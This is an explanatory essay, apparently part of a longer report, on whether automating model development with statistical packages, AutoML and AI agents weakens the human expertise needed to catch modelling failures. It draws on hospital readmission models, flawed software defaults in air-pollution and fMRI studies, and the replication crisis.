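# Whether automating model development erodes the expertise needed to oversee it

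## What building a model involves and what overseeing it requires

A predictive model is a rule, fitted to past cases, that uses facts about a new case to estimate something not yet known. Banks use such models to estimate which loans will default, and hospitals use them to estimate which patients will be readmitted. Model development is all the work of producing a model, from choosing the question and the data to fitting, selecting, evaluating and releasing the model. Software has taken on more of this work over several decades. Statistical packages such as SPSS and SAS run standard analyses on request. Automated machine learning (AutoML) searches for a good learning algorithm and its settings for a given dataset. AI agents, the newest of these tools, are language models that plan, write and run code over many steps with little human input. People are still responsible for the results, and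 the concern is that they get worse at catching failures as the tools do more. How serious this concern is depends partly on what kinds of failures occur.

### A readmission model, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants to know, on the day a patient goes home, how likely that patient is to return within 30 days, so that staff can follow up the people at highest risk.

*Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024), a guide for medical researchers, asks developers to start by defining the patients, the outcome, the setting, the user and the decision. A typical mistake at this stage is choosing a target that poorly represents what the hospital cares about. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) examined four common readmission models and raised doubts about the target of every one. Readmission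 measures hospital use, which depends on insurance, access and willingness to seek care as well as on illness, so a patient who needs a bed and cannot get one counts as a success. No score computed later will reveal this problem, because every score is calculated against the same target. Noticing it requires knowledge of how people come to be in hospital, but hardly any statistics.

Building a model also involves working out who is missing from the data. Strack, DeShazo and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of HbA1c Measurement on Hospital Readmission Rates*, started from 101,766 hospital stays of patients with diabetes, taken from ten years of records at 130 US hospitals and hospital networks. They dropped stays that ended in death or a move to a hospice, because patients who died could not be readmitted and would otherwise look like the healthiest in the data. They also kept only one stay per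 patient, which left 69,984 stays. They could not fix some other gaps. Weight was missing in 97% of cases, and the database did not cover care outside each hospital's own network, so a patient who went to a rival hospital looks like one who stayed well. To catch such gaps, a person has to know which hospitals share a system and what their staff had to enter.

The developer next divides the data into a training set for fitting the model, a validation set for choosing between candidates, and a test set for measuring the chosen one. If hospital stays are divided at random, a patient with several stays can end up in both the training and test sets, and the test no longer measures how the model does on new people. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, divided 422,534 admissions by date and removed from the validation and test sets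 anyone who also had an admission in the training set. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* generally advises against a single split because it leaves too little data for both fitting and checking. It recommends resampling, which reuses the same records for both in turn. Repeat patients cause the same problem in resampling, so with either method someone has to know that two rows can be the same person.

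Features are the columns that go into the model, such as age, length of stay, earlier admissions and diagnoses. Each must be known at the moment of prediction, which for readmission is the day of discharge. Diagnosis codes break this rule, though not obviously, because hospitals finalise them only after the patient has left. Ramadan and colleagues measured the effect for a different outcome, death in hospital. Their models used only diagnosis codes and reached an AUC of about 0.97. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random one who did not; 0.5 is guessing.) The influential codes included brain death and cardiac arrest. Of 92 published studies that predicted an outcome within the same admission, all using one family of public hospital data, 37 used diagnosis codes as features. This is a form of data leakage, in which a model is developed with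 information it would not have in real use. Spotting it takes almost clerical knowledge of when each field is filled in.

Fitting adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the training data. The classic failure is overfitting, where a model matches chance patterns in its training data and so does worse on new cases. The risk grows when the data has many columns and few patients. *Predictive Modeling of the Hospital Readmission Risk from Patients' Claims Data* (Min, Yu and Wang, 2019) had 20,289 columns for drug codes alone before the drugs were grouped into 42 classes. A reviewer has to compare the model's performance on the training data with its performance on new data, and treat a large gap as a warning.

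Developers usually fit many models and keep the one with the best validation score. With enough candidates, the winner's lead is partly luck. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) measures a related loss, using AI agents on machine-learning competitions. When the agent made many independent attempts and submitted the one with the best validation score, that submission landed on average 6.8 percentile points below the agent's best attempt on the hidden test. The gap was only 1.9 points when the agent worked in one long session and kept the same validation code throughout. Part of the gap is noise that no method removes. Still, anyone judging a winning score needs to ask how many models were tried.

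Accuracy can mislead a reviewer who doesn't know the base rate. In the data of Strack and colleagues, about 9% of patients returned to hospital within 30 days, so a model that answers "no" for everybody is right about 91% of the time but finds none of the patients who return. Efthimiou and colleagues recommend checking discrimination, whether patients at higher risk get higher predictions, and calibration, whether about 20 in 100 patients return when the model gives them a 20% risk. It also helps to know how well earlier models performed. Min and colleagues tried many methods, including deep neural networks, on patients with chronic lung disease, and the best AUC was around 0.65. If a new model for the same patients scores 0.95, its reviewer should recheck the feature list.

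After release, a model is used with different patients and computer systems than in development. The developers of one model that Wang and colleagues examined had used insurance claims, but many hospitals feed it their own health records. Claims list the prescriptions that patients collected, while health records list the ones that doctors wrote, so a column with the same name has a different meaning. Problems with a release can go unnoticed for a long time. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a model for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that was already in clinical use when an external check found an AUC of only 0.63, a problem that routine use had not revealed.

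### Which steps the tools took over

Statistical packages automated the arithmetic of fitting models and running standard tests, but users still chose the question, the data and the method. AutoML also automated tuning settings, comparing candidate models and, in some systems, constructing features. *AutoML to Date and Beyond* (Karmaker, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) lists what data scientists still did mostly by hand: formulating the task, labelling cases and building the training and test sets, and turning results into a recommendation. Agents automate more of the work, but unevenly. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) covers 45 agents, most of which focused on exploring data and modelling, with little support for understanding the problem, deployment or monitoring. By October 2026, Brilliantov and colleagues could give an agent a task, the data and 24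 hours in a single session, and its pipelines (the full chain of steps from raw data to predictions) beat about two thirds of human competition entries on average across 14 tasks. The agent did everything from validation and features to selection, but the competitions had already fixed the question, the data and the hidden test.

### What oversight requires

Oversight here means noticing, diagnosing and stopping failures in a model or in the process that produced it. This is a little wider than the usual definition. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring an AI system in use and intervening when necessary. Its account of error detection also applies to development. Success depends on how detectable the error is, how capable the overseer is and whether the available interventions work.

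The failures in the readmission example are hard to detect. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026) uses the term "silent failure" for cases where an agent finishes without an error message but delivers wrong output. Every failure described above can be silent in this sense, because the code can run and produce a plausible number.

*Human-Guided Agentic AI for Multimodal Clinical Prediction* (Pulavarthy, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes how people diagnosed a model's errors in a data science competition. An agent first built a model to predict hospital readmission from admission records alone. Analysts studied the model's errors, then told the agent to add patients' demographics and emergency-department history, look for phrases instead of single words in the discharge notes, and combine five models instead of using one. Macro-F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false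 alarms, rose from 0.846 to 0.896. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026), which covers the whole competition, also credits people with diagnosing modelling failures. But the gain is measured against the agent's first attempt, so we don't know how well the agent would have done with another round on its own. And about half the patients in the competition data were readmitted, so the task didn't test whether the agent or the analysts would avoid the base-rate trap.

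The detection rate, the share of real failures that a review catches, can change quickly. In an experiment on people overseeing agents, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the defective task came straight after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Participants who had missed a defect were often highly confident. The numbers are small, but participants cannot have lost their skill within one task. Their attention most likely lapsed, perhaps partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A low detection rate alone is therefore poor evidence that anyone has lost expertise.

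### Four routes to weaker oversight

There are four ways in which automation could weaken oversight, and arguments about deskilling often run them together.

The *entry effect* is a change in who does the work. Easier tools let less trained people build models, so the average skill of model builders falls even though nobody has become less skilled. Wider access is a stated aim of the field. Karmaker and colleagues want experts in medicine or business to use machine learning directly, and Rahman and colleagues note that agents let people who cannot program do complex analyses. Suppose, for example, that ten analysts each spot eight out of ten planted errors, and ten newcomers who each spot two join them. The average drops from eight to five, although the original ten still spot eight each.

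*Non-acquisition* means that newcomers never learn a skill because a tool does the work that used to teach it. For example, an analyst whose agent joined hospital tables may not have seen the blank weight column that an analyst joining them by hand would probably have seen. *Skill decay* means that trained people lose a skill through lack of practice. *Review overload* means that there is more output than reviewers can examine, which can happen even if nobody's ability changes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents cause all three. It is a position paper and relies heavily on research into other kinds of automation.

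A survey showing that today's model builders know less than those of twenty years ago could not show which route was responsible. To find skill decay, researchers have to test the same people without the tool, before and after a period of relying on it. To find non-acquisition, they have to teach one group of beginners with the tool and another without it, then test both without it. If average skill has fallen but people with equal training and experience do as well as ever, that points to the entry effect. To test for overload, researchers have to vary the amount of work to review while keeping the reviewers the same.

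The remedies differ as well. A hospital can answer the entry effect by training newcomers or by restricting who may release a model. Beginners may need to do some of the work by hand before they automate it, and experts may need regular practice without the tool. None of these measures gives an overloaded reviewer more time, which requires fewer models, more reviewers, or automated checks.

### Counting the failures that get through

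Some simple accounting helps to keep skill and volume apart. Let N be the number of models built, p the share with a serious failure, r the share that someone reviews and d the detection rate. Then N × p models are faulty, reviewers look at a share r of those, and they catch a share d of what they look at. The number of failures that get through is

U = N × p × (1 − r × d)

The formula assumes that faulty models are as likely to be reviewed as sound ones. If reviewers are good at picking out the risky models, they see more than a share r of the faulty ones, and U is smaller. If the unusual cases are the ones that skip review, U is larger. The formula also assumes that every failure caught is stopped.

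All the numbers below are invented. They follow an organisation that adopts a tool, with one quantity changing at each row.

| Change | N | p | r | d | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 100 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| Five times as many models | 500 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 26 |
| Half as many of them faulty | 500 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 13 |
| Half the share reviewed | 500 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 19 |
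| Reviewers catch less | 500 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 20 |

Undetected failures rise from 5.2 to 20, but they would have reached 19 even if d had stayed at 0.6, so in this example volume matters far more than lost skill. Reviewers examine 200 models, up from 80, and undetected failures per hundred models built fall from 5.2 to 4. Whether the organisation is better off depends on whether it cares about the rate of undetected failures or the total number.

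The answer depends on r, because the effect of d on U is proportional to it. Skill matters little where most models are released without review, and a great deal where every model is reviewed. In a hospital that builds three models a year and reviews each one, the same fall in d from 0.6 to 0.5 lets a quarter more failures through.

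## Statistical packages and what their users no longer had to know

Statistical packages were the first of these tools, and people have argued about their effect on users for about fifty years. BMD, a set of programs for medical research from the University of California, Los Angeles, came out in the early 1960s. SPSS followed in 1968, Minitab in 1972, SAS as a commercial product in 1976 and Stata in 1985. R, a free package that people mostly use by writing code, appeared in the 1990s. All of them took over the arithmetic, but it is harder to establish whether they also removed something that had kept analysts careful.

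### One regression, by hand and by package

Linear regression fits a straight line that predicts one quantity from another. Suppose an analyst in the 1950s has records for six patients and wants to know whether older patients stay in hospital longer. In this invented data, the mean age is 65 and the mean stay is 10 days.

| Age | Stay (days) | Age minus mean | Stay minus mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
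| 50 | 4 | −15 | −6 | 90 |
| 55 | 6 | −10 | −4 | 40 |
| 60 | 5 | −5 | −5 | 25 |
| 65 | 7 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 70 | 6 | 5 | −4 | −20 |
| 90 | 32 | 25 | 22 | 550 |

The slope of the line is the sum of the products divided by the sum of the squared age differences:

b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)² = 685 / 1000 = 0.685

Each extra year of age goes with about 0.7 more days in hospital. To see whether chance could explain this, the analyst calculates the stay that the line predicts for each patient and subtracts it from the actual stay to get a residual. The analyst then uses the squared residuals to calculate the slope's standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, which is 0.17. Finally, the analyst divides the slope by its standard error and looks up the result in a printed table. The p-value, the probability of a slope at least this far from zero if age made no difference, is about 0.016.

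Anyone who fits this line by hand has to write 550 in a column where the next largest number is 90. That entry comes from one patient and makes up 80% of the total, so it is hard to miss. The person doing the calculation may then ask why this patient stayed for 32 days. Perhaps no care home had a free place. Without that patient, the slope is 0.1 and the p-value is 0.19. Calculating the residuals also shows that the line predicts an impossible stay of −0.3 days for the 50-year-old.

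With a package, the analyst picks two columns from a menu and gets a slope of 0.685, a p-value of 0.016 and an R² of 0.80, meaning the line accounts for 80% of the variation in stays. These numbers are all correct, but the analyst can't tell from them that the result depends on one person. The same package can draw a scatterplot in a second, which shows the problem better than the column of products does, but an analyst who doesn't think to ask for one can get the result without seeing any sign of the problem.

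Fitting a regression with ten predictors by hand meant solving eleven simultaneous equations, so analysts had good reason to think about which predictors they needed before they started. This plausibly made them more careful. Hand calculation gave them a chance to notice problems, but we don't know how often they did.

The package left the user to judge whether the method suited the data. *Regression assumptions in clinical psychology research practice* (Ernst and Albers, 2017) lists four assumptions behind ordinary linear regression. The relationship must be linear, and the errors, meaning the gaps between the real values and the true line, must be independent of one another, have the same spread everywhere and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. If linearity or independence fails, the estimates themselves can be wrong. Equal spread and normality matter less, and normality makes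 little difference in large samples. Independence is the hardest for software to check because someone has to know which rows belong together, as with the repeat patients in the readmission data.

### Warnings about untrained users

In the 1970s a statistician complained in the British Journal of Psychiatry that packages let experimenters run multivariate analyses, which handle many variables at once, and bypass any statistician who would not simply do as told. The statistician partly blamed psychology journal editors, who liked to publish such analyses, and advised researchers to start with simple graphs. The complaint is mainly about review. When researchers needed a statistician to do the computing, someone with training saw the analysis before it was published. In the formula above, packages could lower r, the share of models that anyone reviews, even if d, the detection rate, stayed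 the same.

By 1991 the people who wrote statistical software were discussing the problem. The National Research Council's *Morning Discussion* (1991) records an exchange at a forum on the software's future. Mike Guilfoyle, who helped people at the University of Pennsylvania analyse data, worried that users who mastered a package then assumed they understood the statistics. He said the technology made things so easy that "people can sit there and fake it". Paul Tukey of Bellcore, a telecommunications research company, replied that people could fake it with the old packages too, and hoped for software that would challenge a grossly inappropriate analysis.

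One such user, Raymond Jason of National Public Radio, was present. Jason had no statistics degree but sometimes had to design experiments and analyse the results. Jason pointed out that anyone could buy statistical software by mail order, and admitted to having come very close to a disastrous analysis. The software's documentation had not helped, but colleagues with more expertise prevented the disaster. This is an example of the entry effect with review still in place, since the software let in someone who made a serious mistake and a trained person caught it.

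Richard Jones of the Philip Morris Research Center described a chemist whose laboratory instrument had built-in statistical software. The chemist was using an equation with four adjustable numbers because it gave a correlation of .998 with the data. A simple logarithm gave .994. The extra .004 hardly justified the more complicated equation, which was more prone to overfitting. The chemist could not have known this from the output, where the higher correlation looked better.

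Panelists Barbara Ryan and Keith Muller thought the fault lay in education. Ryan noted that some people first met statistics in a package's manual, and wondered how much they could learn from software. Paul Velleman saw a chance to teach, since people with a package open and a problem to solve finally want to learn. In a less hopeful exchange, Paul Games of Pennsylvania State University asked whether packages could do anything about researchers who infer causes from mere correlations, and Forrest Young answered that the major packages had recently added those kinds of analyses.

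All of these speakers argued from cases they had come across. These cases show that untrained people used packages and sometimes got into trouble. They don't show how often this happened, or whether these people, some of whom would otherwise have done no analysis at all, would have done better without a package.

In a 2013 blog post, *The Statistics Software Signal*, the data scientist Sean Taylor explained why this question is so hard to settle. He had noticed that papers using Stata and SPSS tended to be worse science, and he offered four reasons. People who don't have to program a method probably won't understand it. When an analysis takes no effort, people run many and report the one that worked, a problem with its own literature. Software that is easy to learn attracts people with little training. And commercial packages keep their code secret, so users who choose them show little concern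 for whether others can check the work.

According to Taylor's first two reasons, the package makes its users worse. The third reason is purely about selection. Taylor trusted results from R more because R is hard to learn, so the people who use it tend to care about statistics. Suppose a survey found fewer errors in papers that used R than in papers that used SPSS. If Taylor's first reason explains the gap, making the SPSS users switch to R would improve their work. If the third explains it, they would make the same mistakes in R or give up. The survey results would be the same in both cases. Taylor had no data to separate these explanations and presented the list as a theory.

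### What users did when someone watched

For *Are assumptions of well-known statistical techniques checked, and why (not)?*, Hoekstra, Kiers and Johnson (2012) recruited 30 PhD students from psychology departments at three Dutch universities, all with at least two years of research experience, and gave each of them six data sets and six research questions. The students worked in SPSS, nearly all at their own desks, and thought aloud while Hoekstra sat beside them and noted what they selected. They had no time limit and could look things up, though only two looked anything up. The questions called for two regressions, two t-tests, which compare the means of two groups, and two analyses of variance, which compare the means of several. The researchers had made two of the data sets clearly violate an assumption.

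All 30 participants chose a suitable technique every time. But they correctly checked whether the data were normally distributed in only 12% of the analyses, and whether the groups had equal spread in 23%. For regression, nobody checked normality correctly, because the few who tried looked at the raw scores instead of the residuals.

An expert might have a good reason to skip these checks, because some methods are robust, meaning they still work when an assumption fails. So Hoekstra and colleagues followed up with a questionnaire. Most of the students could not name the assumptions, and few knew how to check them or what to do if one failed. Most did not give robustness as a reason for skipping the checks.

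The students often consulted Levene's test, which compares the spread of two groups, but only for t-tests, where SPSS prints it automatically. They ran no such test elsewhere, even where it would have been just as relevant. Many statisticians advise against using Levene's test this way, so the students were learning a doubtful habit from SPSS. Still, the t-test output was the only place where most of them encountered the assumption of equal spread.

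Every participant in the study used SPSS, so there is no comparison group that worked without a package. Psychologists who calculated by hand in 1955 may have checked assumptions just as rarely. The study also cannot show whether the students had never learned the assumptions or had forgotten them, since all of them had taken statistics courses. Hoekstra and colleagues expected people to be more careful than usual while being watched, so normal practice could be worse. However, the two assumptions they tracked usually do less harm than others when they fail. A student who ignored normality but noticed a curved relationship would have scored badly while avoiding the more serious mistake.

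Published papers rarely show that the assumptions of linear regression were handled correctly. Ernst and Albers reviewed 893 papers published in twelve clinical psychology journals in 2013 and found 172 that used linear regression. Three of these (2%) dealt with the assumptions correctly and explained how, while ten (6%) dealt with them incorrectly. The other 159 (92%) were unclear, including 144 that did not mention assumptions.

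The most common mistake was to test whether a predictor was normally distributed. The normality assumption in regression applies to the errors, not the predictors. In a trial, for example, the predictor may be 1 for patients who got the treatment and 0 for those who did not. Those values can never be normally distributed, but regression handles them well. Someone who doesn't know this may abandon a sound method for a weaker one. Some of the Dutch students made the same mistake when they tested the raw scores.

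The 92% measures only what papers reported, and some authors may have checked assumptions without saying so. Ernst and Albers also did not compare papers from before and after statistical packages came into use, or papers that used different packages. They did make one informal comparison, with a journal that mostly publishes reviews of earlier studies. There, 11 of 15 papers using meta-regression, a related method, tested at least some assumptions. Ernst and Albers attribute this to the research teams, which usually include a statistician. If they are right, people with ready-made software do check assumptions when someone in the group knows what to check, which supports Ryan and Muller's view that education is at fault.

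### Errors that come with the package

Errors can come from a package's developers as well as its users. Developers choose the defaults, which are the values the software uses unless someone changes them. A good default lets a person who has never heard of the setting get a sensible answer. The expertise has moved from the user to the developer, so if the developer chooses badly, everyone who leaves the setting alone makes the same mistake.

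Shared mistakes are worse than separate ones because averaging does not reduce them. Suppose 90 analysts each estimate the same quantity, with independent errors of typical size s. Some estimates are too high and others too low, so the error in their average is only about s/√90, roughly a tenth of s. If all 90 use a setting that raises the estimate by an amount b, their average is also too high by b, however many analysts there are. Other laboratories that repeat the work with the same package will get the same wrong answer and take it as confirmation.

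### Air pollution and daily deaths

A close real example comes from the National Morbidity, Mortality, and Air Pollution Study, which compared daily deaths with daily levels of airborne particles in the 90 largest US cities. Particles have a small effect from one day to the next, and weather and season influence both pollution and deaths. The researchers, at Johns Hopkins University, used a generalised additive model, which lets temperature and the calendar affect deaths along smooth curves of any shape. A simplified version is

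log(expected deaths) = α + β × particles + s₁(temperature) + s₂(date) + day of the week

where β, the effect of the particles, is the number of interest.

No formula gives the exact answer, so the software fits one term to whatever the others leave unexplained, moves to the next term, and repeats the cycle until the fit changes by less than a set amount. By default, version 3.4 of the package S-Plus stopped when the change fell below 0.001 or after ten cycles. *On the Use of Generalized Additive Models in Time-Series Studies* (Dominici, McDermott and colleagues, 2002) showed that this was too loose for data where the effect is tiny and pollution rises and falls with the weather, because the software stopped before it had finished separating the effects of the two.

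To measure the error, they used data from Pittsburgh to generate 1,000 artificial series of daily deaths, in which particles raised deaths by exactly 0.51% for each extra 10 micrograms per cubic metre of air. With the default settings, S-Plus overestimated this effect by 36% on average. With a far stricter stopping rule and up to 1,000 rounds, it overestimated by 7%. When they reran the analysis on the real data from all 90 cities, the combined estimate fell from 0.41% to 0.27%, or from about 41 extra deaths to 27 for every 10,000 expected. A different method, which used more restricted curves, gave 0.21%. Pooling 90 cities had given the original estimate a standard error of only 0.05 percentage points but had not removed the bias, so the estimate was nearly three standard errors above the corrected figure of 0.27%.

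The study's own team found the fault while testing how much their results changed when they varied the details of the model, as Samet, Dominici and colleagues (2002) recount in *New Problems for an Old Design*. Researchers had been using this S-Plus function widely since the mid-1990s, so finding the fault took about six or seven years. Ramsay, Burnett and Krewski found a second fault at around the same time. The function could also understate the uncertainty of its estimates, and stricter stopping rules did not fix this.

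The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported in June that the discovery could delay a federal review of limits on particle pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency was finalising that review and using estimates from such studies to calculate the risk to the public, according to *Improved Semi-Parametric Time Series Models of Air Pollution and Mortality* (Dominici, McDermott and Hastie, 2004). Samet and colleagues still found strong evidence for their main conclusion, that deaths rise with particle levels, but the estimated number of deaths was smaller.

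These were professional biostatisticians, and Trevor Hastie, who worked on the later repair, had helped to invent the method. Yet Dominici and colleagues report that using the default settings was standard practice in their field until they looked into it. They also cite a vendor support page, which they date to 2000, on how to tighten those settings, so the vendor may have known that the defaults could cause trouble before most users did. A general statistics course would probably not have helped, since it would hardly cover the stopping rule of one function in one package. It did help that experts changed settings everyone else had left alone.

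### Brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen to show which parts of the brain are active. The analysis software divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and tests each one. Because so many tests produce many false positives, the software has to correct for them. A popular method marks every voxel whose p-value is below a threshold such as 0.01, groups marked voxels that touch into clusters, and tests whether any cluster is larger than noise alone would produce.

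The last step depends on how much the noise in one voxel resembles the noise nearby. SPM, FSL and AFNI, the three most common packages, modeled this resemblance as a Gaussian function of the distance r between voxels, exp(−r²/2b²), where b sets the width. In real brains, the resemblance fades more slowly at longer distances. Noise therefore forms bigger clusters than this model predicts, and the packages reported some of these clusters as brain activity.

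Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested the three packages with about 3 million analyses. They explain the method in an earlier version, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015). They took public scans of 396 healthy people who had no task to do in the scanner. They drew two groups at random, used each package to test for differences between them, and repeated this a thousand times for every combination of settings. They also tested single groups for responses to a task that never took place. Any finding had to be false, and a sound method would produce one in about 5% of analyses.

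The packages did much worse. *FMRI Clustering in AFNI* (Cox, Chen and colleagues, 2017) re-examined the published results and found that most of the packages' methods gave false findings in 15% to 40% of analyses at the lenient threshold of 0.01, and in 5% to 15% at the stricter 0.001. A permutation test shuffles the data to estimate how large chance clusters get, so it does not need the Gaussian curve. Its rate of false findings mostly stayed near 5%, though it also failed in some single-group tests.

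The threshold researchers used depended a good deal on their software package. In a review of 484 studies that Eklund and colleagues cite, 65% of FSL users worked at 0.01, the FSL default, and about 70% of SPM users worked at 0.001, the SPM default. AFNI had no default, and its users were more divided. Some of this could be selection, since researchers choose their packages, but most FSL users probably did not arrive at FSL's default independently.

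During the tests the team also found a 15-year-old programming error in AFNI. One of its tools simulated noise to estimate how large clusters get by chance, but it mishandled the edges of the simulated volume, so its cluster-size limits were too low. The team emailed AFNI's developers, who fixed the error on 12 May 2015 and logged the change as minor. Cox and colleagues, who maintain AFNI, reran the simulations with and without the error. It had added at most 1 or 2 percentage points to the false positive rate at the strict threshold and 3 to 5 at the lenient one. At the lenient threshold, the Gaussian assumption raised the rate far more than the error did.

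The headlines still focused on the bug. *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (Neuroskeptic, 2016) collected several, including one from Wired announcing that a bug had called 15 years of research into question. The paper that described the bug had encouraged this coverage. It reported false positive rates of up to 70%, which Cox and colleagues point out was the worst of more than 3,000 results, and it questioned the validity of some 40,000 studies, roughly the number of fMRI papers ever published.

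Nichols soon regretted the second number. The NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016) gives a rough estimate of how many papers the problem affected. About 80% of the 40,000 contained original data, 59% of those corrected for multiple tests, and 79% of those used clusters:

40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 ≈ 15,000

Of these, 24% used a threshold of 0.01 or looser, which leaves about 3,500 papers. Even these are not necessarily wrong, since a strong effect would survive a better test. The journal first declined to print a correction, saying it changed an interpretation rather than a fact, but then agreed. The corrected sentence refers to "a number of fMRI studies" and to weakly significant results.

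Nichols had not expected the same calculation to show that about 13,000 papers had made no correction for multiple tests. Users made that choice themselves, and it affected nearly four times as many papers as the packages' worst setting. Users had also passed around a rule, never endorsed by AFNI's developers, of using the 0.001 threshold and accepting any cluster of ten voxels or more. It produced false findings in 50% to 90% of analyses with almost every method that Eklund and colleagues tried. So when researchers departed from the packages' own corrections, they often did worse.

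Specialists already knew something of the Gaussian problem. Some 15 years earlier, researchers had advised against cluster tests for structural brain images for a closely related reason. SPM's developers replied in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* that the method fails only at low thresholds, and that this was well known. It was evidently not well known to the researchers who used a low threshold because their package supplied it. Specialists could know about a flaw for years while users, who had never needed to learn how the method worked, had no reason to look for it.

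The full test also had to wait for data. Because scanning is expensive, developers had mostly validated their methods on simulated noise, which tends to reflect the assumptions of whoever wrote the simulation. Eklund and colleagues could run the test because hundreds of scans had become free to download. They later answered objections to their design, including the choice of pretend tasks, in *Cluster failure revisited* (2018).

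### What packages improved

But packages also prevented errors. If the analyst with six patients had written 55 instead of 550, the slope would have been 0.19, and no one would have known unless a second person repeated the sums. Packages more or less ended that kind of mistake. They also made it quick to look at the data in several ways. The Johns Hopkins team could hardly have fitted 1,000 artificial series by hand to discover that its estimate was wrong.

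Specialists can also test a shared tool on everyone's behalf. Leland Wilkinson and Gerard Dallal checked the accuracy of widely used programs as early as 1977, and Dominici and colleagues point to reviews from 1998 and 1999 in which Bruce McCullough examined S-Plus, SAS and SPSS. Participants in the 1991 forum already disagreed about how to do this well. Velleman thought standard test data were bound to fail because developers would make sure their programs got the right answer on those data and perhaps nowhere else. He preferred to standardise the algorithms. Muller objected that fixed algorithms would hold back better ones. The brain-imaging case supports part of Velleman's worry, because the packages did well on the noise their developers imagined but badly on noise in scans of real people.

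Some people concluded that users should learn less. In the 1990s, Wood argued in *Computer Packages as a Substitute for Statistical Training?* that managers dislike statistics courses and learn little from them, so a well-designed package could replace much of the training. Wood had tried to build a program to guide beginners to the right probability distribution, but it largely failed because users did not understand what they had to enter. Terms such as "sample size" meant nothing to them, and no help screen could explain how the idea applied to each new problem. Wood came to think that users need to understand the concepts behind a package's inputs and outputs but can treat the calculation as a black box if they test it. For instance, they can plot a regression line over the data, or change a number and see whether the answer moves in a sensible direction.

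Wood's plot would be enough for the six patients, but it would not have revealed either of the faults in the packages, because a slightly inflated pollution effect looks like any other small effect and a false cluster looks like a real one. Confirming those faults required data with known answers, and the skill and patience to run the software on them thousands of times. Few users have these, and most never will, so they depend on someone else to do the testing.

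Once somebody finds an error in a package, the correction can spread the way the error did. S-Plus tightened its stopping rule in version 6.1. AFNI's developers replaced the Gaussian curve with one that fades more slowly and added a test based on shuffling, which brought the rate of false findings close to 5%. These changes help people who install the new versions, but they do not correct papers already in print. In a correction to their article, Eklund and colleagues wrote that the problematic analyses were unlikely to be redone because researchers had archived and shared so little of their data.

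## Cheap repeated analysis and the replication crisis

A package that fits one regression in a second can fit twenty in under a minute, and the analyst can then report whichever came out best. Taylor gave this as one of his reasons for distrusting results from easy-to-use software. Unlike a bad default, this selective reporting can mislead readers even when all twenty regressions are correct.

Repeated analysis undermines the p-value, which is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers in many fields call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. When there is no effect, a sound test still produces a significant result, called a false positive, 5% of the time. Even some people who teach research methods misread a p-value of 0.05 as a 5% chance that the finding is false.

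Journals have long preferred statistically significant results. In the 2010s, groups of researchers began repeating published studies in large numbers, first in psychology, and failed to reproduce many of the findings. This became known as the replication crisis. If software caused much of it by making analysis too easy, that would be serious evidence that automation weakens oversight.

### What repeated tests do to the 5%

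Suppose a hospital analyst tests 20 columns of patient data to see which ones predict readmission, and in truth none of them do. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 find nothing is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the analyst has a 64% chance of at least one false positive. For k tests the chance is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

| Tests (k) | Chance of at least one false positive |
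|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |

In the 1950s, an analyst who needed an hour for each regression would have had to work for 20 hours to reach a 64% chance of at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction is an easy remedy that divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each p-value has to be below 0.0025 to count as significant, and the chance of any false positive drops back to about 5%. But the analyst has to know how many tests to count, which is often unclear in practice.

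Real tests also overlap. Older patients take more drugs, so a test of age and a test of drug count will often be wrong together. If two tests always agree, the chance of at least one false positive stays at 5%. A correlation of 0.5 between their results lowers the chance only slightly, from 9.75% for two independent tests to about 9.1%.

Analysts depart further from the formula when they choose their tests as they go. An analyst might drop an unusual patient, then switch from 30-day to 60-day readmission, checking the result each time and stopping once p falls below 0.05. An analyst who stops at the third test would have run more if it had failed, and the risk of a false positive depends on how many more. Someone who plots the data first and tests only the group that stands out has run a single test, but has in effect compared all the groups by eye. Neither analyst could say what k was, and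 both may feel they did nothing wrong.

Checking early also makes false positives more likely. A researcher who tests the data halfway through collection, and again at the end if the first result isn't significant, has about an 8% chance of a false positive instead of 5%.

### What happened when researchers repeated published studies

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) reports an attempt by the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, to repeat 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. Teams chose from a limited pool of articles published in 2008, asked the original authors for their materials, and publicly registered their plans before collecting data. Of the 97 original studies that had reported positive results, only 35 (36%) gave a significant result in the same direction when repeated. The average effect, measured as a correlation,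 fell from 0.40 to 0.20. Half of the findings in cognitive psychology replicated, compared with a quarter of those in social psychology.

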